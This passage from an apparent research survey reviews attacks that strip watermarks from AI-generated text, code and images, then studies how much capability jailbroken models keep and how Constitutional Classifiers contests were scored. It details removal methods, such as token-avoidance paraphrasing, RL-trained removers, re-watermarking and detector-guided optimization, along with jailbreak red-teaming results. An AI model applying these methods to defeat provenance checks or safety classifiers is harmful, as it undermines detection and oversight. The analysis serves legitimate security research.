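Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the assumptions separately. They used a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, to write stories, essays and news articles under three watermarks, KGW, SIR and Adaptive. The last two take the meaning of the preceding text into account. Their seven editing tools ranged from replacing single words for up to 1,000 steps to rewriting the whole document up to 100 times.

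g can't be calculated directly because the table of step probabilities for all possible texts is far too large, so the researchers looked for traces of the starting text. For each prompt, they took two responses and ran the attack on one of them. They showed a language model both originals and an attacked version, and asked which original the attacked version came from. If the walk had mixed completely, the model could have done no better than chance.

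Llama-3.1-70B traced the origin in 98.84% of 4,555 tests. To pass a test, it had to pick the correct original for every version sampled along a walk, about ten on average, with the originals shown in both orders. GPT-4o traced all but four of the rest, and OpenAI's o3-mini traced those four. In a harder version of the test, the program rewrote sentences for 500 steps, and the prompts were so detailed that the two originals closely resembled each other. Together, the models still traced all 54 texts, although Llama alone traced only 76%.

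To test the judges, Harel-Canada and colleagues collected 795 comparisons between a watermarked text and a version of it with up to 20 changes. Several of the researchers compared the texts without knowing which was the original. They preferred the original 441 times and the changed version 13 times, and called the rest ties, so the changes had clearly made the text worse in many cases.

They then used automated judges to assess whether each change had preserved the text's quality, counting a tie as preserved. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o trained on some of these human verdicts, reached an F1 score of 77.4%. F1 combines how often a judge's verdicts are right with how many of the relevant cases it finds, and a perfect score is 100%. About a quarter of the changes this judge approved had made the text worse.

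In the conference version of the paper, Harel-Canada and colleagues calculate how such errors add up. If 71% of a judge's approvals are correct, the chance that it approves at least one degraded version within ten steps is about 97%. This probably overstates the problem, because the calculation treats the errors as independent and the attacker submits only the last version. The judge also compares each new version with the original, so it has further chances to catch an earlier mistake. But a judge that misses a certain kind of error once may well miss it every time.

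Finally, they ran the complete attack. GPT-4o was too expensive for so many steps, so they used a cheaper judge, with an F1 of 69.8%. The attack counted as a success if the final detection score was less than two standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. It succeeded in 26.1% of cases, averaged over all combinations of watermark and editing tool. Ten volunteers then compared up to 20 of the successful texts from each combination with the originals. They judged about 60% to be worse, which lowered the success rate to 10.5%.

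### Islands of good texts

Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that the graph of good responses is connected. Suppose a prompt asks for a story, and both *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* would be excellent answers. An attacker turning one into the other by small edits would have to pass through mixtures of the two, most of them muddled. If no mixture is good enough, an attacker who rejects every loss of quality can never get from one story to the other. Writers normally pass through many bad versions, such as half-finished sentences, on the way to a good one.

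This objection is to the assumption of irreducibility, so running the attack longer doesn't answer it. Zhang and colleagues had considered a milder case, where the graph is disconnected because of good texts that the model would almost never write. They suggest weighting each response by how likely the model is to produce it. That solves the problem for unlikely texts, but not for two likely essays with different arguments.

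An attacker could accept a temporary loss of quality, or make larger changes that jump from one island to another. Larger changes fail more often and can be slow. In the experiments, the judge approved about 80% of single-word replacements but only 36% to 54% of whole-document rewrites. One document-rewriting tool took 213 seconds per step, or almost six hours for 100 steps, while rewriting a single sentence took less than a second.

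### A text can lose its mark and still be traceable

Complete mixing is enough to remove a watermark, but it isn't necessary. The attacker only has to remove the feature that the detector measures. In the example with ten word choices, a student who stops after ten accepted changes has, on average, left three or four places untouched. The walk is far from mixed, yet the detector misses the essay about 90% of the time. Even after complete mixing, anyone could match the student's essay to the original, because all the other words are the same.

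Harel-Canada and colleagues' results show the same pattern. Rewriting sentences removed one of the three watermarks from 74.7% of texts. (Their tables are inconsistent about whether it was KGW or SIR.) Yet the models could identify the source of every text that sentence rewriting produced. In one of the hardest cases, GPT-4o could no longer identify the source of an essay on space exploration after 108 rewrites. The text still mentioned NASA's plan to return to the Moon by 2024 and the prospect of finding helium-3 there. These details identify the original essay, but a detector that counts green words doesn't use them.

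The tracing test therefore shows that these tools couldn't mix the walk completely, as the proof requires, but it doesn't show that the watermarks survived. The removal rates are better evidence of whether they did. The averages of 26.1% and 10.5% understate the attack's success, because they include editing tools that hardly ever worked and that an attacker would avoid. After human review, the best tool for each watermark succeeded on about 18%, 23% and 49% of texts. An attacker who could also see the detection score and stop when it was lowest would have removed the watermark more often, in 36.4% of cases on average before human review.

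These numbers are still much less favorable to the attacker than those of Zhang and colleagues, and the human review improves on a judge that counted slight damage as zero. But the 49% figure depends on a review of only 20 texts, 13 of which the volunteers found at least as good as the originals.

The figures for the judges date from early 2025. Harel-Canada and colleagues expected that cheap reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, might become accurate enough to guide the attack. Models have become much better and cheaper since then, so 77.4% is probably too low for a good judge today. Attackers were also never limited to the judge's accuracy, since a patient student can read the final essay and correct it by hand.

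### When separate islands do not protect the mark

For computer code, a later proof does not require a connected graph. In *Disappearing Ink*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied watermarks that depend on short runs of tokens. Their attacker applies random, reversible rewrites that never change what a program does, such as renaming variables or adding lines with no effect. These rewrites divide the working programs into separate groups, and a random walk never leaves the group where it began.

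The walk still mixes within its island, though. If the detector's scores have the same distribution on each island as over all working programs, a condition the paper calls distribution consistency, the detector is no more likely to flag a random point on the island than a random working program. It then misses the attacked program with probability close to 1 − f, as in the original theorem.

To test the condition, Zhang, Li and colleagues took 1,620 watermarked Python programs with an average z-score of 5.9 and ran 30 random walks of 100 steps from each. In 96.1% of cases, a statistical test found no significant difference between the resulting scores and those expected of unmarked code. At a 5% significance level, about 5% of cases should fail by chance even if the condition always holds. Thirty walks per program could be too few to detect a small leftover signal, but no strong signal remained.

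They also tried off-the-shelf obfuscators. They measured the chance that the detector scores a watermarked program higher than an unmarked one, where 50% means the detector is useless. Before the attack, each of the three watermarks could exceed 90% on one of the models while keeping most of the model's coding ability. Afterward, almost all results were between 40% and 60%. Three of the four obfuscators broke none of the programs that had passed their tests, and the fourth broke 0.21%.

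Code also gives the attacker a much better quality oracle than essays do, since a program either passes its tests or fails them. But passing tests is only part of what makes code useful, and the study didn't measure readability. Some obfuscators replace meaningful names with single letters, which doesn't matter to someone who only wants to run the program, but a student would have to explain the names to a teacher who reads the code.

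### Marks that depend on the content

Islands could protect a watermark if the mark depended on which island the text was on. A model asked for a story might use the key to choose the characters' names or the plot. Rewording the sentences without changing those choices would leave the mark in place. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the attacker change the content too, since the attacker is as free as the model to choose any names the prompt left open. Changing a name is easy, but it may be hard to replace an essay's central argument through small edits that never lower its quality. For code, Zhang, Li and colleagues outline a watermark that depends more on what a program means, but only as a proof of concept.

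A developer who strengthens a watermark must also keep the text good. In experiments by Harel-Canada and colleagues, the Adaptive watermark was the hardest to remove, but its texts averaged 16 grammatical errors before any attack, compared with fewer than four for unmarked text from the same model. A few badly garbled texts account for much of the difference, including one with more than 250 errors. Falahati and Golab prove in *Fragile by Design* that such a conflict is unavoidable under idealized paraphrasing, where no watermark can be both robust and imperceptible.

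*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) proves an impossibility result without a quality oracle or a perturbation oracle. It treats the mark as a coded message and the attack as independent random damage to the message's symbols, and finds the exact amount of damage beyond which no such watermark can be robust. For a message made of bits, the limit is half the bits. Unlike the random-walk theorem, this result gives developers a number to compare with an attack. It does not show whether an attacker can damage that much of the code and still have a usable text or picture.

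## Do practical watermark removers keep text and images good?

Most practical watermark removers rewrite the whole text or image in one pass. This suits users such as students with deadlines, who are unlikely to run a random walk of several hundred small edits. These removers don't need a quality oracle while they run, but without one they may damage the output without detecting it. Papers from 2025 and 2026 report that removers got nearly all short texts, and many kinds of watermarked images, past the detector. The evidence on whether the results were still usable depends on how the researchers measured quality, which they mostly did with software.

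### Avoiding the surprising words

The obvious way to attack a text watermark is to have a language model paraphrase the text. Hwang, Park and Ok (2025), in *LLM Watermark Evasion via Bias Inversion*, tested this against seven watermarks on texts of 230 tokens. Averaged over the seven, paraphrasing with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, got 80.4% of the texts past the detector, but paraphrasing with GPT-4o-mini got only 49.6% past it. A paraphrasing model tends to reuse the original's words, including the green ones.

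Their own attack makes the model avoid those words, although the attacker doesn't know which words are green. A watermark has the most influence where many words would fit, so a word that was hard to predict is more likely to be there because of the watermark. The attacker uses a public language model to compute each token's probability and lists the less probable half. A model then paraphrases the text while the attacker's program lowers the score of every listed token at each step, which reverses the watermark's nudge toward green tokens. The attack takes about eight seconds per text and needs neither the key nor the detector.

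The list will contain mistakes, but it only has to be right often enough. Suppose the detector flags a text when its share of green tokens reaches some threshold, and the paraphrase keeps the average chance of a green token at least δ below that threshold. For a text of N tokens, Hwang and colleagues prove that

Pr[ detected ] ≤ exp(−Nδ²/2)

With 230 tokens, half the vocabulary green and a z-score threshold of 4, the detector flags text when about 63% of its tokens are green. An attacker who holds the rate to 43% has at most a 1% chance of being caught. At 53%, the formula guarantees only that the chance is below 32%, but this bound is very loose. If the tokens were independent, the chance would be about 0.1%. The attacker only needs to bring green tokens back to roughly their ordinary frequency, not eliminate them.

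The attack got 99.8% of texts past the detectors with Llama-3.1-8B and 99.5% with GPT-4o-mini. These figures measure only evasion, so the researchers also had GPT-4o score how well each text kept the original's meaning. A score of 5 meant perfect fidelity, 4 allowed slight differences in nuance but no changed facts, and 3 meant that only the main idea survived, with important details lost or altered. The researchers varied the penalty on the listed tokens for SIR, the watermark that had best resisted the other attacks.

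| Penalty on listed tokens | Texts that evade detection | Average meaning score, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain paraphrase) | 54.2% | 4.76 |
| 2 | 88.2% | 4.62 |
| 3 | 97.2% | 4.48 |
| 4 (used in the main tests) | 99.6% | 4.24 |
| 6 | 99.6% | 3.45 |
| 9 | 99.6% | 2.94 |

Raising the evasion rate from 54% to 97% lowers text quality by about 0.3 points, and gaining the last two or three percentage points lowers it by nearly as much again. Penalties above 4 damage the text without improving evasion. Strong penalties can also make the model repeat the same phrase over and over, so the attack program checks for repetition and retries with a weaker penalty. At the chosen setting, it had to retry for fewer than 3% of texts.

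In one example from Hwang and colleagues, a watermarked article describes a Singapore businessman and his wife's supermarkets. The rewrite keeps his age, his fortune of nearly $1 billion, the 13 shops and the 5,000 employees, while the z-score falls from 6.03 to 0.83. But the writing is stiffer. For example, a chain of popular supermarkets becomes "an acclaimed supermarket franchise with currently 13 locations". Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o-mini's rewrites sometimes sound unnatural. A teacher might notice this, even though a score for meaning doesn't measure it.

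### Training a model to remove the mark

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLCracker*, argue that earlier tests used paraphrasers that nobody had optimized for the job, and so made watermarks look safer than they were. They define the robustness of a watermarked text X as the smallest change in meaning that gets it past the detector:

r(X) = min d(X, X′), over rewrites X′ that the detector misses

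where d is a distance in meaning and the minimum covers every paraphrasing model and prompt the attacker is allowed to use. Nobody can compute this directly, because there are too many models and prompts to try. But any successful rewrite gives an upper limit on r, so a better attack can only lower the estimate of a watermark's robustness.

An attacker who can query the detector can easily do better by writing several paraphrases and keeping one that passes. In the paper's test on EWD, a green-list watermark, a 3-billion-parameter model succeeded 32% of the time with one paraphrase and 89% of the time with twenty. The paper's main attack is for people without a detector. It trains the paraphrasing model by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces rewrites and a program rewards the better ones. One reward is for staying close to the original meaning. Another favors tokens that an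 ordinary model would choose after seeing only the question over those it would choose after seeing the watermarked answer. Training used 100 watermarked texts of 500 tokens each and took 30 to 90 minutes on four data-center processors, depending on model size.

Huang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the rewrite evades the detector and scores above 0.7 on P-SP, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. Their best result on texts of 1,500 tokens was against the Unigram watermark, where the trained 3-billion-parameter model succeeded 98.5% of the time, with an average similarity of 0.92. Against the other five watermarks, the same model succeeded on 66.5% to 77.8% of texts.

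Unigram may be a special case because it uses the same green list throughout, so a model trained on texts marked with one key could learn which words to avoid. The researchers found that training on texts marked with several different keys hardly weakened the attack, but they tested this only on three other watermarks.

Even the lower figures are far above what a model not trained to remove watermarks achieves on long texts. When asked to paraphrase, GPT-4o succeeded against EWD on 71% of 500-token texts but only 10.3% of 1,500-token texts, because a longer text gives the detector more evidence. A 1,000-word essay is closer to 1,500 tokens than to 500.

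### How much the quality condition removes

Results for an older attack called SIRA show how much these success rates depend on how success is defined. SIRA blanks out the surprising words in a text and has a model fill the gaps. Hwang and colleagues counted only evasion, and in their tests with Llama-3.1-8B, SIRA succeeded on 92.7% of short texts. Huang and colleagues found that it removed the Unigram mark from 88% of long texts, but only 0.5% of the rewrites passed their similarity condition, and the average similarity was 0.47. The two studies used different models and text lengths, but the 88% and 0.5% figures come from the same experiment.

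Plain paraphrasing had the same problem, but it was harder to see. With the 3-billion-parameter model, paraphrasing removed the mark from 20.5% of long Unigram texts, and the average similarity over all texts was a respectable 0.85. But only 3.5% of the texts were both unmarked and similar enough, so about five in six of the unmarked texts had lost too much of their meaning. Reporting the removal rate and the average similarity separately would have hidden this, because most of the rewrites that kept the meaning also kept the mark.

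The trained attack does well under the joint condition, but its similarity score is somewhat suspect. The researchers used P-SP both in the training reward, with 0.85 as the line between good and bad rewrites, and to grade the results, so the model may have learned to raise that particular score. P-SP turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists, which can miss a wrong date or a reversed claim, and it doesn't measure writing quality.

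Neither paper's main results include judgments by human readers. This is a serious gap because volunteers in Harel-Canada and colleagues' study rejected many rewrites that an automatic judge had approved. The newer attacks use better models and might do better with readers, but neither paper shows this. Like Diaa and colleagues, both teams also measured faithfulness to the original rather than the quality of the answer.

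The evidence that removal works is fairly strong for someone who wants the same facts in other words, but weaker for a student who needs the same grade. Removers are also likely to improve. When a 4-billion-parameter model reasoned before paraphrasing, its success rate on 500-token EWD texts rose from 39.3% to 76% without any special training.

### Pictures, and what a fidelity score counts

Image researchers usually compare the attacked picture with the original pixel by pixel. The most common score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, measured in decibels:

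PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / average squared pixel error)

A higher PSNR means the two pictures are more alike. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, a PSNR of 29 corresponds to a typical error of about 9 levels, and a PSNR of 18 to about 32. A second score, SSIM, compares local patterns of light and contrast, and equals 1 for identical pictures.

In *Disentangle and Drop*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to split a picture into two parts. One resembles a grayscale version and holds the visible structure. The other holds color and fine detail, and they trained the network to put the watermark there too. The attack discards 98% of the second part, rebuilds the picture from what is left, and then repairs it with a light pass through an image generator and a restoration network. The attacker doesn't need to know which watermark the picture carries.

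The attack was tested on seven watermarks with one fixed setting. For the six that store a message in bits, the detector misread 40% of the bits on average, compared with 50% for guessing. PSNR and SSIM, which measure image similarity, were 28.98 and 0.902. The seventh, Tree-Ring, only signals that a mark is present, and the detector missed it in 47% of pictures after the attack.

The attack could remove more only by damaging the picture. At the most aggressive setting Li and colleagues tried, the detector misread 52.1% of the bits and missed Tree-Ring in 90% of pictures, but PSNR fell to 17.99 and SSIM to 0.464. When they required a PSNR of at least 29, no setting raised the bit error rate above about 41%. They treat the high-damage result as a boundary rather than a usable attack, which seems right for anyone who wants the picture itself.

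A 40% error rate may not be enough to hide a watermark reliably, either. Stable Signature, one of the six, stores 48 bits, and the attack left about 31 of them correct on average. A test that allows 1% false alarms flags a picture with 34 or more correct bits. If the errors were independent, roughly a quarter of the attacked pictures would still be flagged, even though the attack had ruined the message. Li and colleagues also say that the attack still needs to be tested on keys the network has never seen.

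Fidelity scores can also rule out attacks that would suit a real attacker. In the same study, cropping made the Tree-Ring watermark undetectable in every picture and left StegaStamp, a watermark designed to survive being photographed, with 48.6% bit errors. The cropped pictures had a PSNR of about 10, which indicates severe damage, but viewers of the pirated boxing match in Gilmer and colleagues' example would accept a crop. Cropping barely affected some other watermarks, so it isn't a general remover, but a defender who relied on PSNR would wrongly dismiss it as a threat to Tree-Ring and StegaStamp.

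### Putting another watermark on top

Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026), in *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, removed a picture's watermark by running a watermarking tool on the picture, which requires almost no skill. A tool built to add watermarks is also good at removing them because both tasks involve finding a small change that alters a detector's result.

For marks that a tool adds to a finished picture, the best attack was usually to apply the same tool again with a different message. A tool called ZoDiac worked best against Tree-Ring and Stable Signature, where the image generator builds the mark in as it makes the picture. An attacker who doesn't know which watermark is present can train a classifier to recognize it. One such classifier was right for 95.3% of pictures similar to its training data and 87.8% of pictures from another collection.

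The table gives results for the full attack, including the classifier's mistakes, on 500 pictures per watermark from that other collection. The detectors were set to flag 1% of unmarked pictures. The older attacks rebuild the picture with an image generator or an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and reconstructs it. The last column gives the best result from the older attacks that did no more damage than the second watermark.

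| Watermark | Still detected after re-watermarking | Still detected after the best comparable older attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel Seal | 2.9% | 8.0% |
| Stable Signature | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Video Seal | 4.6% | 26.0% |
| StegaStamp | 22.2% | 98.4% |
| Tree-Ring | 28.0% | 96.0% |
| ZoDiac | 46.4% | 97.8% |
| WAM | 86.2% | 1.4% |
| RoSteALS | 99.2% | 100% |

No single removal method defeats every watermark. WAM mostly survived the second watermark, but a pass through an autoencoder removed it almost completely. An attacker can choose the more effective method, so a defender should look at the lower number in each row. By that standard, only RoSteALS remained almost always detectable, but the detector read only 74.9% of its message bits correctly, and its error correction typically needs at least 90%. The provider would know that the picture was marked but could not recover the message, which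 might identify who made it.

Whether this counts as success depends on the attacker's goal. Destroying the message is enough to avoid being traced, but passing an AI picture off as a photograph requires removing every sign of a watermark. Re-watermarking leaves a new mark, which was almost always detectable. A detector that checks for one particular message would miss the picture, but one that checks for any mark of this type might catch it.

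Bulychev and colleagues report that their attack damages image quality less than half as much as the strongest older attacks. They measure damage by combining eight automatic scores, each rescaled to the range found among the attacked pictures in their study. The combined score shows which attack does more damage, but not whether a viewer would notice it. In an example printed in the paper, they see no difference between the clean picture, the marked one and the one marked twice, while the older attacks leave severe flaws once they are strong enough to hide the mark. This is their own judgement of one picture, and the study has no ratings from viewers.

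### Removing too much

An attacker who makes every bit of the message wrong can still be caught, even with full access to the detector. A picture with no watermark should match a 48-bit key in about 24 places by chance, so matching in none is as suspicious as matching in all 48. A careful provider therefore uses a two-sided test, which for 48 bits and 1% false alarms flags any picture with fewer than 15 or more than 33 matches.

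Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LiBRA*, compared an attack that keeps pushing the bits toward the wrong answer with one that aims for chance. Both look inside the detector to see how each change to the picture would alter its reading of the bits. Their objective for the second attack is

(c − 0.45)²

where c is the detector's average confidence that a bit matches the key. If c is too high, the attack pushes it down, and if it drops below 0.45 the attack pushes it back up. Separate penalties keep the picture close to the original.

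On Stable Signature, the two-sided test caught every picture from the inverting attack. Running that attack for 100 steps instead of 25 lowered SSIM from 0.955 to 0.921 without improving the attack. When the attack aimed for near-chance confidence instead, the test caught only 3% of pictures, at an SSIM of 0.970. Across four watermarks, with 5,000 pictures each, detection fell to 0–5%, with SSIM between 0.970 and 0.982.

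Removal and image quality improved together here, although they usually conflict. As Ye and colleagues moved the target from 0.30 to 0.50, detection fell from 44% to 2% while SSIM rose from 0.962 to 0.973. Most of the remaining damage comes from compressing and rebuilding the picture, which is necessary because the attack works on a compressed version. These steps alone, without any attack, lower SSIM to 0.976.

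This precision depends on access to the detector's internals. Attackers without that access can have an image generator redraw the picture, which in the same comparison left 9% of pictures detected, but at an SSIM of 0.793. Knowing the key matters much less than seeing inside the detector. When Ye and colleagues replaced the key with a random string, detection rose only from 3% to 4%.

The results are also specific to one detection test. A detector that also checked how much the confidence varied from bit to bit caught 64% of the attacked pictures, though the attack hadn't been adapted to that detector.

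### A proof for attackers with a distance budget

These attacks were all tested on watermarks with no guarantee against them. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) offers a watermark with a proof that it resists removal. The proof assumes a limit on how far the attacker may move the picture's hidden starting point, so it belongs with the distance rules rather than the quality rules.

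A diffusion model gradually turns random numbers into an image. Stable Diffusion 2.1 starts from 16,384 of them. Some watermarks use a secret key to choose which of these numbers are positive and which are negative. The detector approximately reverses the process to recover the numbers, then checks their signs. An attacker who knows this can target the numbers closest to zero, whose signs flip with the smallest changes.

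An earlier defense applied a secret rotation to the numbers to hide which directions mattered from attackers. Lee and Chang show that an attacker can recover the rotation by sending the detector many altered samples. The attacker repeatedly adds random noise to a marked sample, keeps the versions that escape detection, and looks for directions that the successful changes share. They estimate that this takes at least on the order of 16,384², or about 270 million, queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. They accept that this is prohibitive in practice, but an attacker would need to do it only once because every picture used the same rotation. They also point out that detectors are becoming public. Google already lets people check for its SynthID watermark, and Anthropic has announced a detection service for its text watermarks.

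Their scheme adds a fresh rotation for every picture. The long-term secret rotation now protects a random number specific to that picture, from which the detector reconstructs the fresh one. What an attacker learns from one picture is therefore of little use on the next. If ε is the largest distance by which the attacker may move the starting numbers, the theorem is

Pr[ attacker with budget ε removes the mark ] ≤ Pr[ random noise of size √2·ε removes it ] + a negligible amount

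The factor √2 accounts for an attacker who might discover which half of the space holds the long-term part and which holds the fresh part, and put the whole change into one of them. A change of fixed length spread over half as many dimensions is √2 times as large in each. Within that half, the attacker can't tell which directions matter, so a carefully chosen change works no better than noise.

Suppose, for illustration, that the detector tolerates up to 20% of the signs being wrong. The starting numbers have a standard deviation of 1, and random noise with standard deviation σ flips a share τ of their signs when σ = tan(πτ). Flipping 20% therefore takes a σ of about 0.73. The best attack covered by the proof needs a change of at least about 0.51 per number, which is less than a third smaller.

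The proof covers attackers with realistic computing power who have seen many marked and unmarked samples. They may also send the detector a large batch of queries, but only before they receive the picture they want to clean. It doesn't cover attackers who adjust each query based on the last answer, or who follow the detector's internal signals step by step, as in Ye and colleagues' attack. The guarantee also depends on how well the mark survives random noise. If noise of size √2·ε would remove the mark, the theorem doesn't rule out removing it with a change of size ε.

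Above all, ε doesn't measure how good the picture looks. A mirrored picture is just as useful for many purposes. If running the process backwards on it gave mirrored starting numbers, nearly every number would swap places with an unrelated one, and the typical change would be about 1.4 per number, far beyond the 0.51 in the example. A defender could check mirrored copies too, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this will work. Cropping the picture, redrawing the scene with another model or making a different picture that serves the same purpose could also exceed the budget.

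Lee and Chang report that their watermark withstood noise, JPEG compression and attempts to regenerate the picture. These experiments tested particular attacks, and the theorem gives no further guarantee when an attack exceeds the budget. To use the theorem to guarantee that the watermark survives in useful pictures, someone would have to measure how far the edits that viewers accept move the starting numbers, then show that the watermark survives random noise √2 times that size.

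## How much ability does a model keep when it is jailbroken?

Someone who jailbreaks a model to get expertise they lack may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one. Watermark removal is easier to check, because a student can read the reworked essay before handing it in and anyone can see whether a picture is still intact. In a harmless example from Nikolić and colleagues, a program reworded a math problem so that it compared two smugglers' pay, in kilograms of contraband, after 20 shipments. The jailbroken model explained its reasoning in detail but answered 7 kilograms, when the correct answer was 20.

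Wrong answers from a jailbroken model would hinder a beginner most. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) argues that a non-expert who wants to make a weapon needs specific answers to nearly every question that comes up, and that those answers must be reliable because the non-expert can't check them. Anthropic applies a similar idea in its draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which measures what an attacker gains over existing tools. A jailbreak gets a lower rating if an expert has to pick out the few outputs that work.

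Breaking a model's safeguards would do limited harm if the jailbroken model were wrong often enough. Whether developers can rely on this depends on how much a jailbreak reduces the model's accuracy.

### Making a model refuse harmless questions

The ability a model loses when jailbroken is hard to measure with dangerous questions. Judging the answers takes expertise, and the tester also needs a version of the model without safeguards, to see how well it answers when it isn't jailbroken. Nikolić and colleagues avoided both problems by making models refuse questions that have known, harmless answers.

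They did this in three ways. For some tests, they used the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the attacker could not edit, to tell the model not to answer math or biology questions. For others, they fine-tuned the model on examples of refusals. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, refused 99.6% of grade-school math problems with the system prompt and 95.5% after fine-tuning.

The third method relied on the existing safety training of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. GPT-4o reworded math problems to mention bombs or drug trafficking without changing the numbers, and Claude refused 92.8% of them. Strange wording could cause mistakes by itself, so the researchers also made versions about unicorns and magic potions, which Claude had no reason to refuse. They compared Claude's accuracy on these with its accuracy on the bomb and drug versions when jailbroken.

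For each jailbreak they calculated a success rate S, a jailbroken utility U and a jailbreak tax T:

S = Pr[ the model gives an answer ]

U = Pr[ the answer is correct, given that there is one ]

T = (B − U) / B

where B is the original model's accuracy, before anyone made it refuse. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the grade-school problems. Suppose a jailbreak gets it to answer 800 problems out of 1,000, and 600 of the answers are right. Then S is 80%, U is 75%, and the tax is (93.9 − 75)/93.9, or about 20%. The absolute loss is 18.9 percentage points.

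The tax leaves out the 200 problems that the model still refused. Leaving them out makes sense for an attacker who can't check answers, because the attacker can see a refusal and try again but can't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

The eight jailbreaks differed widely in how much accuracy they preserved. When Llama 3.1 70B was instructed to refuse, a simple counter-instruction caused no loss of accuracy on either subject. Fine-tuning the refusals away and filling the prompt with examples of answered questions each caused little loss. A method in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request had a tax of 91% or 92% on grade-school math (the paper gives both figures), which leaves an accuracy of about 8%. Because some attacks restored nearly all of the model's accuracy, the losses under the others can't be a side effect of training the model to refuse.

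A jailbreak's success rate also did not predict how much accuracy the model lost. Two jailbreaks got Claude to answer more than 99% of the reworded problems, so they would have scored almost perfectly on a test that counts only refusals. Yet accuracy fell by as much as 26% in that part of the study.

Taxes on different kinds of tests aren't directly comparable, though. The biology questions had four options, so a model that had lost all its knowledge could still get 25% by guessing. Llama 3.1 70B originally scored 79.2%, so a fall to 25% would be a tax of 68%. On the math problems, where the model has to produce a number, complete failure would be a tax of about 100%.

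### How a deployed defense defines a useful answer

Developers who test real safeguards with dangerous questions also have to decide what counts as a successful jailbreak. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) score responses on whether they "meaningfully facilitate harm". Anthropic sets a numerical pass mark in its tests of Constitutional Classifiers, which are separate models that monitor a conversation and block it if it appears harmful. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which it calls a constitution.

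The pass mark comes from Sharma and colleagues. A version of the model without safeguards first answers each forbidden question, and a language model turns the key points of those answers into a rubric, or marking list. A grader, also a language model, then counts how many points a jailbroken answer contains. If R is that count and R₀ is the average for the unprotected model, the answer passes when

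R ≥ R₀ / 2

If the unprotected model averages eight points on a question, four are enough.

Sharma and colleagues used this rule in a contest that offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that gets past the safeguards on most of the forbidden questions in a domain. The questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By the company's estimate, about 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it. None of their 113 reports met the standard on all ten questions, and nine met it on more than six. When the graders required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report met the standard on more than five. This early version of the classifiers also blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for it to be deployed.

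The participants exploited the grading rubric as well as attacking the model. Some reworded a harmful question into a harmless one whose answer happened to contain many of the rubric's points. Others got the model to write at great length, so that it mentioned more of the points by chance. Sharma and colleagues think many answers with fairly high scores were much less helpful than the unprotected model's. The rubric therefore probably made the classifiers look weaker than they were, which is safer for a defender than overestimating them.

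A rubric based on the unprotected model's answers measures how much of their content the jailbroken model still gives. It can't show whether those answers would work, so it is closer to the "same content" rule for watermarks than to a test of whether an attacker would succeed.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) kept the half-score rule for a later series of tests with eight questions. They call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it passes on more than five questions. The table shows what paid attackers found against four versions of the defense.

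| Version | Attackers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Jailbreaks that passed on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

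The production version refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic and withstood about 1,700 hours of attack, a much better combination than the 2025 prototype offered. The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the versions reliably. If the production version had been as weak as the first one in the table, we would expect attackers to find about four vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, with a roughly 12% chance of finding one or none. This estimate treats each discovery as independent, and the researchers also replaced half of the questions partway through the series. Experts outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for the third version, although Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools.

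They also tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It normally scored 74.2%, but under two attacks of a type that had evaded the first version of the classifiers, it scored 32.3% and 49%. Those are drops of about 42 and 25 points, or 56% and 34% of its normal score. Since guessing gets 25%, the first attack left Opus 4 with little of its ability on these questions.

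The gap between those numbers worried Cunningham and colleagues, even though the numbers themselves could give a developer some comfort. If one attack keeps much more of the model's ability than another, attackers can probably find a third that keeps even more.

### The loss shrinks as models improve

Later in 2026, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested this with many more attacks. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, they applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. They tested Opus 4.6 twice, the second time letting it think as long as possible before answering. Most of the jailbreaks came from professional testers or from outsiders whom Anthropic had paid to attack its safeguards, whereas earlier studies had relied mainly on academic attacks.

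The five benchmarks consisted of harmless multiple-choice questions. They were GPQA Diamond; WMDP, which tests knowledge related to bioweapons; VCT, on practical virology; ProtocolQA, on laboratory procedures; and CloningScenarios, on planning work with DNA.

Because an attacker would try different ways of asking, the researchers tested every question with ten prompting methods, such as asking for an explanation first or asking the model to criticize its own answer. They kept the best score for each jailbreak and benchmark. No single method was best more than about 20% of the time. A tester who used only one would have overestimated the accuracy lost to jailbreaking by several points, which a persistent attacker could recover by trying other methods.

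Zhu and colleagues report both absolute and relative losses. The absolute loss is the drop in accuracy under a jailbreak, in percentage points, and the relative loss is that drop divided by the model's normal accuracy. Haiku 4.5 fell from 64.6% to 39.1% on GPQA Diamond, an absolute loss of 25.5 points and a relative loss of 39.5%. Unlike the tax that Nikolić and colleagues defined, these figures include every question, so a refusal counts as a wrong answer.

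The table averages the study's results over all five benchmarks and 28 jailbreaks. Small mismatches are due to rounding.

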